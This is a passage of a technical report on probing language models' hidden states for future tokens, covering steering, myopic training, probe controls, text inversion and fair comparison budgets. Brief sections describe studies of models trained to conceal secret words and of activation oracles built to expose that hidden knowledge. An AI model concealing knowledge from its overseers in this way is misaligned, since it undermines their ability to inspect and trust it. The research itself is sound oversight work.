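An intervention can also fail because it changes the wrong part of a state. Suppose a state holds the same answer in two numbers, both +1 for "York" and both −1 for "Diego", and the model's output depends only on the second number. A probe that uses only the first number is right every time, but changing that number doesn't affect the output. Steering along the probe's direction therefore fails, even though the model uses the information.

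Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared readability and steering in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in their training. Probes identified the answer almost perfectly from the earliest point tested, after 1,000 training steps. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the state and measured how far the correct answer's score moved relative to its closest rival. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was no larger than expected from random directions of the same length. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions, so the five that Xun found are weak evidence of any effect. In four of them, steering made the correct answer less likely.

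The tasks involved controlled contrasts in answer format, not tokens several positions ahead. The measurements were also too imprecise to detect small effects in the largest models. The largest average effect anywhere was 0.016, while the typical effect of random edits was about 0.029 in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B. Xun reports that stronger edits didn't help, and that a smaller test on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results. The study is good evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful steering direction. It can't show that the models ignored the information, because they may have used it along another direction.

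Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid the probe's direction by taking one from the model's own output step. To change "The key is on the table" to "The key are on the table", they increase the margin

margin = score("are") − score("is")

In the last layer, the direction that raises this margin fastest is d = u("are") − u("is"), the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. An edit of length ε at angle θ to d changes the margin by

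ε · ‖d‖ · cos θ

A probe direction at right angles to d therefore has no effect on the choice between the two words, however accurate the probe is.

Khorasani and colleagues scored each edit on whether it changed the intended property and left an unrelated one alone. On sentences from Wikipedia, their method reached a combined score of 0.87 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.77 for the best method that used a probe's direction. However, these scores came from separate probes applied to the edited states, not from the words the model then wrote. The main tests also edited the last layer, just before the next token. An edit there can force "are" even if the model doesn't normally represent the subject's grammatical number, so a successful edit doesn't show what information the model was using.

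A second version of their method adjusts the current state to make chosen later tokens more likely. It works backwards from those tokens through averaged word embeddings. This is closer to the question about "York", but it shows only that someone can push the state towards a later word. Patching with states from ordinary runs is a better way to test whether the model had already prepared that word.

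### Why unused information may be there at all

It is unclear why Qwen3-32B encodes rhyme information at the line break if later tokens don't depend on it. Wu and colleagues tested whether models compute such information because training rewards them for helping later predictions (pre-caching) or as a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs). Their method, myopic training, drops the gradient terms that adjust the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones. Later tokens can still attend to earlier states. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the myopic model and an ordinary one.

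They first built a task that rewards preparation. Each position n receives a random number x(n) and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is x(n). If it is on, the output is a sum over the ten previous positions:

y(n) = Σ sin(10 · x(n − i)), summed over i = 1 to 10

The sine of x(n) is useless at position n but may be needed at the next ten positions. A two-layer model can compute one sine at each position in layer 1 and add up ten of them in layer 2. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute all ten at once in layer 2, which is much harder.

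| Loss after | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

With losses divided by p, a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. Myopic models did little better, while ordinary models nearly solved the task. Linear probes found the sine of x(n) in the ordinary models after layer 1. The probes could not have computed it from x(n), because x(n) and its sine have almost no linear relationship. Even at p = 0.01, when about 90 per cent of the sines are never needed, the ordinary models learned to compute them in advance.

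The gap was much smaller on English text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch. Cross-entropy was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model without access to earlier positions. Earlier states therefore helped a lot, but most of that benefit didn't depend on training them for later tokens. Another model, which received its past states from the ordinary model and learned only to predict the next token, reached 3.26, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones. These results fit the breadcrumbs explanation better for small models.

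Pre-caching appears to matter more in larger models. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size from 70 million weights upwards. But these models started from ordinary pretrained weights and were trained only briefly after that, so some of the gap could reflect how much a larger model has to relearn when myopic training no longer maintains what it learned in pretraining. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation to help.

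Myopic training doesn't remove the effects of using the same weights at every position. To separate these effects from pre-caching, Rofin and colleagues trained models with one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. When they combined this with myopic training, the later text could not influence the first set of weights.

These experiments explain how information about later tokens can get into a state, but they use myopic training, which produces a different model, instead of probing an existing one. A small myopia gap therefore can't show whether GPT-J's state at "in" contains "York", or whether GPT-J uses that information.

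## Rule out what the probe knows by itself

A probe may output "York" from GPT-J's state at "in" even if the state doesn't encode that prediction. The probe may have learned that "York" is common two tokens after "in". It may also decode "Madison Square Garden" from the state and add the city from an association it learned in training. A large probe may have memorised the answer from similar states in its training data. Each explanation needs its own control, because a probe that passes one can still fail another.

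### Word statistics

The easiest baseline to beat is a unigram model, which ignores the state and always predicts the most frequent tokens. A bigram model also uses one visible word. For the marginal target at k = 2, it is a table of how often each token occurs two places after "in". For a probe that also receives "New", it is a table of how often each token follows "New". The counts should come from a large body of text, because a table built only from the probe's training set will lack many pairs and be too easy to beat.

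A linear readout fitted to h(6, 0), the embedding of "in", works much like the table for "in", so layer 0 is a convenient baseline. Subtracting its score from a higher layer's can understate what the context adds. Both probes should therefore receive the embedding, as in the conditional measure of Hewitt and colleagues. They tried both calculations on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its embeddings. With subtraction, the lower layer added 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the upper layer added 0.16. With the embedding in both probes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the upper layer's apparent deficit relative to the lower layer concerned information the embedding already supplied.

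A probe that beats a bigram table uses more than one word of context, but it may still be completing a longer phrase that it recovers from the hidden state.

### Mismatched states and untrained models

A researcher can also keep the probe unchanged and give it a state from another text. If a transplant run receives "New" and a state from a sentence about a museum in Paris, but still outputs "York", the word came from "New" and the soft prompt. The comparison is stricter if the other text also ends in "is located in", because then only the earlier words differ.

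A mismatched state can push the probe's score below what guessing would achieve. For example, a state from a text about Hollywood may lead the probe to predict "Angeles", which is worse than ignoring the state. Training a new probe on mismatched pairs gives a fairer baseline, because that probe learns to ignore the state and rely on word frequencies. Either way, the control shows only that the original probe uses something in the state, which could be the arena's name.

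Another control replaces the language model with a copy whose weights are random. The copy's states still differ from text to text, so a probe can learn something from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. It also cites Zhang and Bowman's finding that limiting the probe's training data helps separate trained representations from random ones. If the probe does better on the trained model, however, the reason may be that training made the earlier words easier to recover. The control is also of little use for transplants, because a model with random weights can't continue a text.

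### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's own proposal measures how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, and used that label wherever the word appeared. No linguistic knowledge helps with such labels, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

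selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences, using states from ELMo's lower layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

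A control task for future tokens could assign each vocabulary entry a random "future" token and train the probe to output it. A high score would mean that the probe can memorise such pairs, so it could also have memorised that "York" follows "New". A low score would not rule out that the probe relies on word statistics, because real pairs are more regular than random ones. For example, many place names follow "in", and a probe can learn that pattern without memorising each pair.

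*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that can be adapted to close this gap. Its probes predict which states from a worked solution will lead to the right answer when transplanted. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks the link to individual states. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure; random guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

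For future tokens, the equivalent would be to shuffle the targets among states that share the same last word. A probe trained on the shuffled targets could learn the full bigram table but nothing else.

Critics have questioned what selectivity measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, note that a lookup table with no trained weights is the best possible solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task, so the measure favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although another test in the paper found it the most selective. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, since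 it also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the state. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this reading. Selectivity was higher in ELMo's upper layer than in its lower layer (31.4 against 26.0), although accuracy on the real labels was slightly lower, and they suggest that words are easier to identify in the lower layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs no tuning for selectivity. It counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so the bits a probe uses to memorise thousands of arbitrary pairs add to the total.

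### The same text without the state

None of these controls stops a probe from reconstructing the earlier text and predicting from that, so the natural comparison is with a predictor that receives the text directly. Jung, Kim and colleagues made this comparison for events in stories in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026). They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 500 stories each. Another language model marked 23,355 events and labelled each for whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. An event could have more than one label.

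A linear probe predicted the labels of later events from the hidden state at the end of each event. For the text-only predictors, an embedding model turned the story so far into a vector of 3,072 numbers, either by embedding it whole or by averaging the embeddings of its chunks, and the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to that vector. They trained both kinds of predictor on the same 300 stories per model and tested them on 100 others. The score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the label's frequency for a predictor that can't distinguish positive cases from negative ones.

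| Next event | Label frequency | Better of the two text predictors | Last three sentences | Hidden state | Gain over the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.643 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.081 |

The hidden states scored higher than the text predictors in all four models, and the gains were statistically significant. But the text predictors achieved 57 to 81 per cent of the hidden states' improvement over label frequency. The counts of sentences and tokens so far were enough to raise the score for OLMo from 0.472 to 0.541. In three models, an embedding of only the last three sentences scored higher than both main text predictors, which reduces the hidden states' gain to 0.079 for OLMo, 0.034 for Qwen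 and 0.066 for Mistral.

Beyond the next event, the hidden states never significantly beat both text predictors. Their lead was between 0.008 and 0.027 at the second event. At the fifth, the better text predictor was ahead in three of the four models, by 0.057 in Mistral. The hidden states still predicted at least the next four events better than label frequency did in every model, and up to the ninth in Gemma, so a study without text predictors would have reported long-range lookahead.

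Stories have lasting features, such as an unresolved quarrel, that make some kinds of event more likely, and both predictors can detect them. The advantage at the next event could come from a much shorter forecast, because marked events were only 344 characters apart on average. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger text predictors might do better.

They then tried to steer the stories by adding the probe's direction for relationship events at every step of generation. In OLMo, at a strength of 16 standard deviations, steering towards relationships raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. At 32, the changes were 26 and 33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards relationships contained no events. Adding a random direction lowered the share by 7 to 8 points, so part of the fall came from the disturbance itself. In Gemma,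 where the probe worked about as well, no strength produced the intended changes both ways, and at 16 and above every steered story broke down. The OLMo result shows that the direction can influence events, but because steering began before the first word, it doesn't show that the state at the end of one event normally determines the next.

### Text inversion in generative probes

In text inversion, a decoder recovers the source text from an activation and answers from that text. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish privileged information, which is available only from a model's internal states, from information anyone could get by reading the text or prompting the model.

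The researchers first tested six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. A decoder trained to answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations was right 64 per cent of the time, while transplanting activations without any training was right 38 per cent of the time. The same model reached 64 per cent when it received the original text and the question, but no activations. The researchers then trained an inverter to reconstruct the text from the activations of one layer, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy was also right 64 per cent of the time, so the test can't distinguish a decoder that interprets activations from one that recovers the text and answers from it.

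Reconstruction from a single state was harder, but the model still answered about 30 per cent correctly. Transplants with one fixed target layer gave the correct answer about 10 per cent of the time. That rate rose to 38 per cent only when a correct answer from any target layer counted.

Li and colleagues used invented people to show that plausible guesses can look like privileged information. When the people's attributes fitted their names, a decoder with no prior information about them named the right country 72 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3 per cent after the researchers shuffled the attributes, which made the names uninformative.

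Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this with their activation oracles, the decoders that take activations and a question. On their version of the shuffled test, training raised accuracy in open models from about 5 to 14 per cent, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The facts were only in the studied model's weights, so the input text could not have supplied them. In another test, a model had learned to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracles named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on internal states.

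*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 conference paper, is more pessimistic. Publicly released oracles performed at or near chance on three tasks where recovering the nearby text couldn't help. When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12. Another task compared activations for the same words in two runs, one where the model had a crucial fact and one where it didn't. The oracle gave the same verdict on both runs in 53 of 54 cases.

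The same researchers got better results when predicting neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that were predicted. For upcoming tokens, the oracle scored about 0.38, compared with 0.30 for a language model that saw the tokens at the probed positions. For preceding tokens, the oracle scored 0.45 and the language model scored 0.20.

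The gap of 0.08 is weak evidence of a forecast because the activations had access to all the earlier text, while the language model was given only a short segment. The larger gap for preceding tokens shows that the oracle does recover text from outside the segment, and that text would also help it predict what comes next. A language model given all the preceding text would be a better comparison.

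Running the oracle without activations tests what it can answer by itself. On topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently loosened the censorship it inherited from the original model, so its answers were not evidence of what the activations contained. The paper recommends this ablation as a standard check.

### Replies and better tests

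Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the near-chance performance to calibration. The oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which lowers their accuracy even if they give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct than when it isn't. When they asked an oracle whether a model was giving in to the user's opinion, its accuracy was 0.50 but its AUROC was 0.83. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, since the pessimistic study also measured AUROC on such a task and found only 0.60.

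They also found that oracles need more than one activation. When asked why a model was about to abandon its current line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the final activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The higher score exceeded that of the studied model answering from the full text, though only the oracle had extra training. With all their improvements combined, the oracle's benchmark average was 0.435, compared with 0.244 for the original training recipe.

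Holding the text fixed and changing the model is a cleaner way to control for text inversion. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train by reconstructing activations from descriptions, and applied them without further training to copies of four models. Each copy had learned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". At positions where the text was identical, the description named the word that copy concealed 12 to 25 per cent of the time, and a word concealed by another copy at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Neither the text nor the decoder's knowledge can explain the difference. But the copies had learned never to write these words, so the result demonstrates access to hidden knowledge rather than to upcoming tokens.

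*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion visible instead of trying to prevent it. An inverter writes out the text it recovers from a single state, and a separate frozen model answers questions from that text alone. This method beat the best earlier decoder by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist questions and 9.3 on detail questions.

The design suggests a good baseline for future tokens. An inverter reconstructs the text from the state at "in", a language model continues the reconstruction, and we count how often it writes "New York". A probe that does no better than this may be relying on text inversion. The baseline could be too strong if the inverter includes predicted future tokens in its reconstruction, although training it only to reproduce the source text discourages this.

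### Is a text-only baseline too strict?

Pimentel and colleagues prove that beating a perfect text-only predictor is impossible. Let C be the text, f(C) the states the model computes from it, and Y a property to be predicted, such as a later token. By the data processing inequality, f(C) has no more information about Y than C does. If different texts always produce different states, a function f⁻¹ can turn the states back into the text, and the same rule applies to that step:

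I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; f(C)) ≥ I(Y; f⁻¹(f(C))) = I(Y; C)

Both ends are equal, so the states contain exactly as much information about Y as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. Real probes are far from perfect. In the Pimentel experiments, states from a multilingual model predicted parts of speech better than context-free word vectors did in only 5 of 11 languages. Some measured gains were negative, which would be impossible with perfect probes.

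For GPT-J, the strictest text-only baseline is a second copy of GPT-J, which always reproduces the greedy continuation. A linear probe that fails to beat this baseline may still have found information about future tokens in the activations. Whether a text-only baseline is fair therefore depends on what the probe is claimed to show.

To show that the state at "in" contains information about "York", a probe needs to outperform guesses based on word frequencies and a probe given mismatched states. It doesn't need to outperform a predictor that reads the text. This is a modest claim, since a state that encoded only "Madison Square Garden" would satisfy it.

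"York" is more accessible in the hidden state than in the text if it is easier to extract from the state. Testing this claim about usable information requires a text-only baseline with a predictor as powerful as the probe. Jung and colleagues used the same linear probe on the hidden states and the text, but they first passed the text through a large embedding model. They therefore compared two processed versions of the story, and a better embedding model could erase the hidden states' advantage even if the states stayed the same.

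The claim that GPT-J has already worked out "York" by a given layer is harder to support. Even a probe that beats every text predictor might only be reading the arena's name in a convenient form and supplying the city from its own training. To rule this out, the target has to be something the probe can't compute from the name. A researcher could teach the model that invented arenas stand in randomly chosen invented cities, train a probe on some of the arenas, and test it on the others. The probe's training would cover the cities but not which of them each test arena belongs to. This reverses Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which the probe has to learn the random pairs, by teaching them to the model instead.

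Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on invented people. They trained a linear probe on a model's states for 160 people and tested it on 40 others. The probe averaged 25 per cent accuracy, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. Guessing among ten equally common answers would give 10 per cent, so the states probably contained some facts the model had already retrieved. With only 40 test people and possibly uneven answers, the margin over guessing is uncertain.

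## Match budgets and metrics across methods

A probe can pass every control and still outscore another for reasons unrelated to the hidden states, such as more training data, a stronger decoder or extra text in its input. Pal and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-J shows the combined effect of these differences. The model is old, but the study ran four kinds of probe on the same hidden states. The table shows how often each probe's top guess matched GPT-J's, at whichever layer worked best.

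| Probe | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, learned prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Transplant, hand-written prompts | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear readout to a later hidden state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear readout to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Bigram table | 20.1% | – | – |

The learned prompt was the most accurate method at all three offsets beyond k = 1, and it did best on states from layer 14 of 28. At k = 1, where the last layer was best, the readout to a hidden state scored 98.0 per cent and the learned prompt 97.0. The test covered only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably raised the scores of all the probes. On multi-token names like "New York City", the learned prompt's accuracy at the three offsets was 44, 42 and 37 per cent, slightly below its overall accuracy, so the result doesn't depend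 on such names.

Pal and colleagues report that the learned prompt beat the best alternative by about 25 points on average. That matches its average lead over the better of the two linear readouts at each offset. But at k = 3 and k = 4, the hand-written prompts beat both linear readouts and trailed the learned prompt by only 14 and 10 points, respectively.

### Unequal resources

Pal and colleagues acknowledge that 100,000 training tokens is a small sample, that they tested only one model, and that other baselines were possible. The criticisms below go further and are this report's own reading of the published setup.

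| Probe | Training tokens | Trained weights per layer | Weights per training token | Later tokens supplied at k = 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to the vocabulary | 100,000 | 206 million | 2,064 | none |
| Linear, to a hidden state | 100,000 | 16.8 million | 168 | none |
| Learned prompt | 10,000 | 41 thousand | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Hand-written prompts | none | none | – | 1, 2, 3 |

The learned prompt outperformed the linear readouts despite training on a tenth as many tokens, but it had other advantages. A state transplanted at layer 14 passes through GPT-J's remaining 14 layers, which contain almost 3 billion weights, whereas a linear readout applies only one matrix.

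The prompts also received the true tokens between the state and the target, which may be why their scores don't fall steadily with distance. Accuracy with the hand-written prompts rose from 20.8 per cent at k = 2 to 36.5 per cent at k = 4. A score that mainly measured what the state encodes about later tokens would be unlikely to rise with distance. The supplied tokens could explain the rise, because a language model given three consecutive tokens of a text can often predict the fourth.

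A run with the intermediate tokens but no transplanted state would show how much those tokens contribute. Pal and colleagues don't report one, but their plot of accuracy by layer includes something close. A transplant after the last layer, layer 28, can't affect later tokens, so the soft prompt for that layer was trained to predict "York" from "New" alone. That makes it a text-only baseline with the same decoder and the same number of trained weights, though the paper doesn't state its accuracy as a number or use it as a baseline.

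The scores at k = 1 suggest that the readout to the vocabulary needed more training data. A linear readout at the last layer could reach almost 100 per cent, but this one reached only 85.7, so the missing 14 points reflect a poor fit rather than a lack of information in the hidden state. A similar loss at k = 2 would account for much of the 21-point gap to the learned prompt. However, the readout to a later hidden state has a twelfth as many weights and scored barely higher, so a lack of data is probably not the whole explanation.

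Both kinds of prompt scored 97.0 per cent at k = 1, although a transplant after the last layer should reproduce GPT-J's prediction every time. Numerical precision or the way the paper counts layers might explain the 3-point gap.

The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. At k = 2, the readout to a hidden state was more accurate than the hand-written prompts (29.2 against 20.8 per cent) but had much worse surprisal (14.1 against 8.8, where lower is better). Pal and colleagues compute surprisal from the probability that GPT-J assigns to the probe's top guess once the true intermediate tokens are in place. A prompt that has received "New" will usually produce a guess that can follow "New", even when the guess is wrong. A linear readout hasn't received "New", so GPT-J may assign the readout's wrong guesses a probability close to zero.

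With 1,000 test tokens, each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The difference between the two linear readouts and the learned prompt's recovery from 43.7 to 46.9 per cent could both easily be noise. The paper describes a training sample and a test sample but no validation set, so Pal and colleagues probably chose the best layers on the test tokens, which inflates every score a little. They also write that the learned prompt did better than the linear readouts after every type of token. Their table shows one exception, capital letters without a leading space, but that category has only about 24 tokens.

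The learned prompt's 19-point lead over the better linear readout at k = 2 is far too large to be noise. It is good evidence that GPT-J's later layers extract more from a middle-layer state and the next token together than a linear readout extracts from the state alone, but how much of the lead comes from the next token is unknown. At k = 3 and k = 4, the prompts have two and three extra tokens, so the comparison provides very little evidence about which method reads the state better.

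### No single budget is neutral

An obvious repair would be to give every method the same budget, but the winner then depends on which budget the researcher equalises.

When all probes get the same number of training examples, a small number favours probes with few weights and a large number favours probes with many. With 10,000 examples, a readout to GPT-J's vocabulary would have about 20,000 weights per example. With tens of millions, it might outperform every other method that reads a single state without extra text, but few researchers would collect that many examples.

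Giving each method the same number of trained weights can lead to absurd designs. To match the learned prompt's 40,960 weights, a linear map between hidden states would have to compress each state to five numbers, because each number requires 2 × 4,096 weights. A soft prompt with as many weights as the full linear map would need 4,096 vectors, twice the longest input GPT-J accepts. Counting trained weights also ignores the billions of frozen weights that a transplant uses.

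Whether two methods use equal computation depends on whether the count includes producing the hidden states. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight and token, and passing the error back through frozen weights takes about as many again. By this estimate, one pass over the training data takes about 10 trillion operations for a linear map between hidden states and about 2,600 trillion for a learned prompt. If each sampled token needs its own run over its context of about 518 tokens, producing 100,000 hidden states takes about 620,000 trillion operations, and producing 10,000 takes a tenth of that. With these operations included, all 28 learned prompts together take less computation than the linear readouts, unless the prompts need more than about seven passes over the data.

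The number of tuning trials is an easy budget to overlook. Twenty trials cover most of the sensible settings for a linear readout, where the main choices are the layer, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. A transplant adds the wording of the prompt, the target layer and the scale of the inserted vector, so twenty trials cover a much smaller share of its settings. But giving the transplant more trials biases the comparison in its favor, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

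Pimentel and colleagues reject any cap. They argue that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in a representation. That advice is sound if the only goal is to learn whether the state at "in" contains anything about "York". It doesn't help compare how easily different methods can get at the information, because a complex enough probe would make all states that preserve the text look alike.

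### A curve instead of a budget

A learning curve avoids having to choose one number of examples. The researcher trains each probe on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 positions and plots its cross-entropy on new text. Here are two invented probes that change places:

| Training examples | Probe A, bits per token | Probe B, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
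| 100,000 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Probe A might be the linear map between hidden states and probe B the readout to the vocabulary. If A performs better with 10,000 training examples but B performs better with 100,000, a study that tests only one of those sizes would miss part of the comparison. The full learning curves would show that A learns faster and B ends up better.

A probe may be able to extract more information even after its learning curve flattens. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that probes in earlier studies stopped improving after some amount of data, while adding new kinds of data kept helping. This is a reason to train future-token probes on a few positions from each of many documents rather than many positions from a few documents.

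Minimum description length turns the curve into a single number. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who has both the hidden states and the target tokens, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender transmits the targets in blocks. Nothing is known at the start, so the first block costs log₂ K bits per token, where K is the number of possible tokens. Then both sides train the same probe on what has arrived so far and use it to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂ q(y) bits for each token y. The total is called the online codelength:

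codelength = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ qᵢ(y), summed over all later tokens

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and qᵢ is the probe trained on everything before the current block. For GPT-J's vocabulary, log₂ K is 15.6 bits. With blocks that end at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, the two probes in the example cost

A: 1,000 · 15.6 + 9,000 · 9.0 + 90,000 · 7.5 ≈ 772,000 bits

B: 1,000 · 15.6 + 9,000 · 12.0 + 90,000 · 9.0 ≈ 934,000 bits

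A has the shorter code, although B predicts better by the end. The codelength is closely related to the area under the learning curve, so B's poor early predictions make its code longer.

Voita and Titov found an actual case of this when they repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with real and random part-of-speech labels. A probe on ELMo's word embeddings predicted 93.7 per cent of the real labels correctly and 96.3 per cent of the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the embeddings seem to encode the random labels better. But the online codelength was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones, because the probe needed far more examples to memorise arbitrary pairs of words and labels. A probe that has only memorised that "York" follows "New" should have a long code for the same reason.

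Their companion post, *mdl probes* (2020), adds that codelengths were more stable than accuracies. Two layers of ELMo had accuracies of 97.48 and 97.31 per cent with one random seed, and 97.38 and 97.48 with another, so the better layer depended on the seed. The codelengths differed clearly between the two layers with both seeds.

Description length still depends on the size of the dataset. If the sender goes on to a million tokens, the last 900,000 take 7.0 bits each with A and 6.6 with B. This brings the totals to about 7.07 million bits for A and 6.87 million for B, so B now has the shorter description. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, make this objection to earlier measures, which are computed for a dataset of a given size. They propose fixing the loss instead, and one of their measures counts the examples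 a probe needs to reach it. In the example, A needs 10,000 examples to reach a loss of 7.5 bits and B needs more, but only B is known to reach 6.6 bits.

Their other measure, surplus description length, counts the bits a probe spends beyond what the best possible probe would need. Computing it requires the best possible loss, which researchers seldom know. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses the trained probe's test loss instead. For 100,000 tokens, A's excess is 772,000 − 700,000 = 72,000 bits and B's is 934,000 − 660,000 = 274,000 bits. B took almost four times as many excess bits to learn, which is useful to report next to its better final score.

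These measures work best for comparing probes of the same general type. A transplant with a hand-written prompt involves no training, so its curve is flat, but it works only because the receiver already has GPT-J. Sending GPT-J's weights at 16 bits each would take nearly 100 billion bits, far more than any other part of the codelength in the example. If the codelength excludes the weights, it hides a huge advantage of transplants. The choice to include them depends on whether the researcher wants to know what a simple probe can extract from the state or what GPT-J itself can extract.

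### What each method sees, trains and outputs

The methods differ in more than their budgets:

| Method | Sees | Trains | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | one hidden state | one matrix per layer and offset | a probability for every token |
| Masked completion | cached states of the whole text, in all layers | nothing, placeholder vectors, or adapters | a probability for every token at each placeholder |
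| Transplant, hand-written prompt | one state, the prompt and any supplied tokens | nothing | a continuation, with probabilities |
| Transplant, learned prompt | one state and any supplied tokens | a few input vectors per layer | a continuation, with probabilities |
| Trained decoder | one or more states, sometimes a question | an adapter or a whole language model | free text |
| Activation patching | the original text and a state from a contrasting run | nothing | a change in the model's own output |
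| Text-only baseline | the visible text or part of it | the same as the probe it is compared with | the same as that probe |

No study published by early December 2026 appears to run all these families on one target. Several make narrower matched comparisons. *LightMTP* tests every model on the same positions, and Goel and colleagues compare ways of guessing tokens at equal block complexity, but each study covers only one kind of method.

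Comparisons among generative probes are fairly careful. Zhao and colleagues gave each method a single state from the last token, retrained all the trained decoders on the same data, and ran the untrained transplants on the same test set. They followed each original paper's training setup, so they did not equalise tuning across methods. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also tests transplants and trained decoders on the same questions. It scores the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares text embeddings. Neither score has an obvious equivalent for a linear readout that outputs a probability for "York".

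Even two probes in the same experiment can be impossible to rank if they are scored with different metrics. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues scored their probes for later tokens by accuracy and their probes for later hidden states by squared error, which cannot be converted into each other. They could have put both on the same scale by passing the predicted states through the model's output step and scoring the resulting token probabilities.

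Jung and colleagues came closest to a full comparison in their October 2026 study. They applied linear probes, text-only predictors and steering to the same target, the type of event that comes next in a story. They divided the data by story, chose layers on validation stories, gave each test story equal weight, and resampled whole stories to compute their intervals. They didn't test masked completion, transplants or trained decoders, and their target is a label with three parts, not a token. Their procedure is still a good template for comparing token probes.

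### A protocol for comparing the methods

A fair test on a frozen model could go as follows:

1. Sample the positions before running any method, and assign whole documents to the training, validation and test sets.
2. Let the model write one sampled continuation at each position, and use the same tokens as targets for every method.
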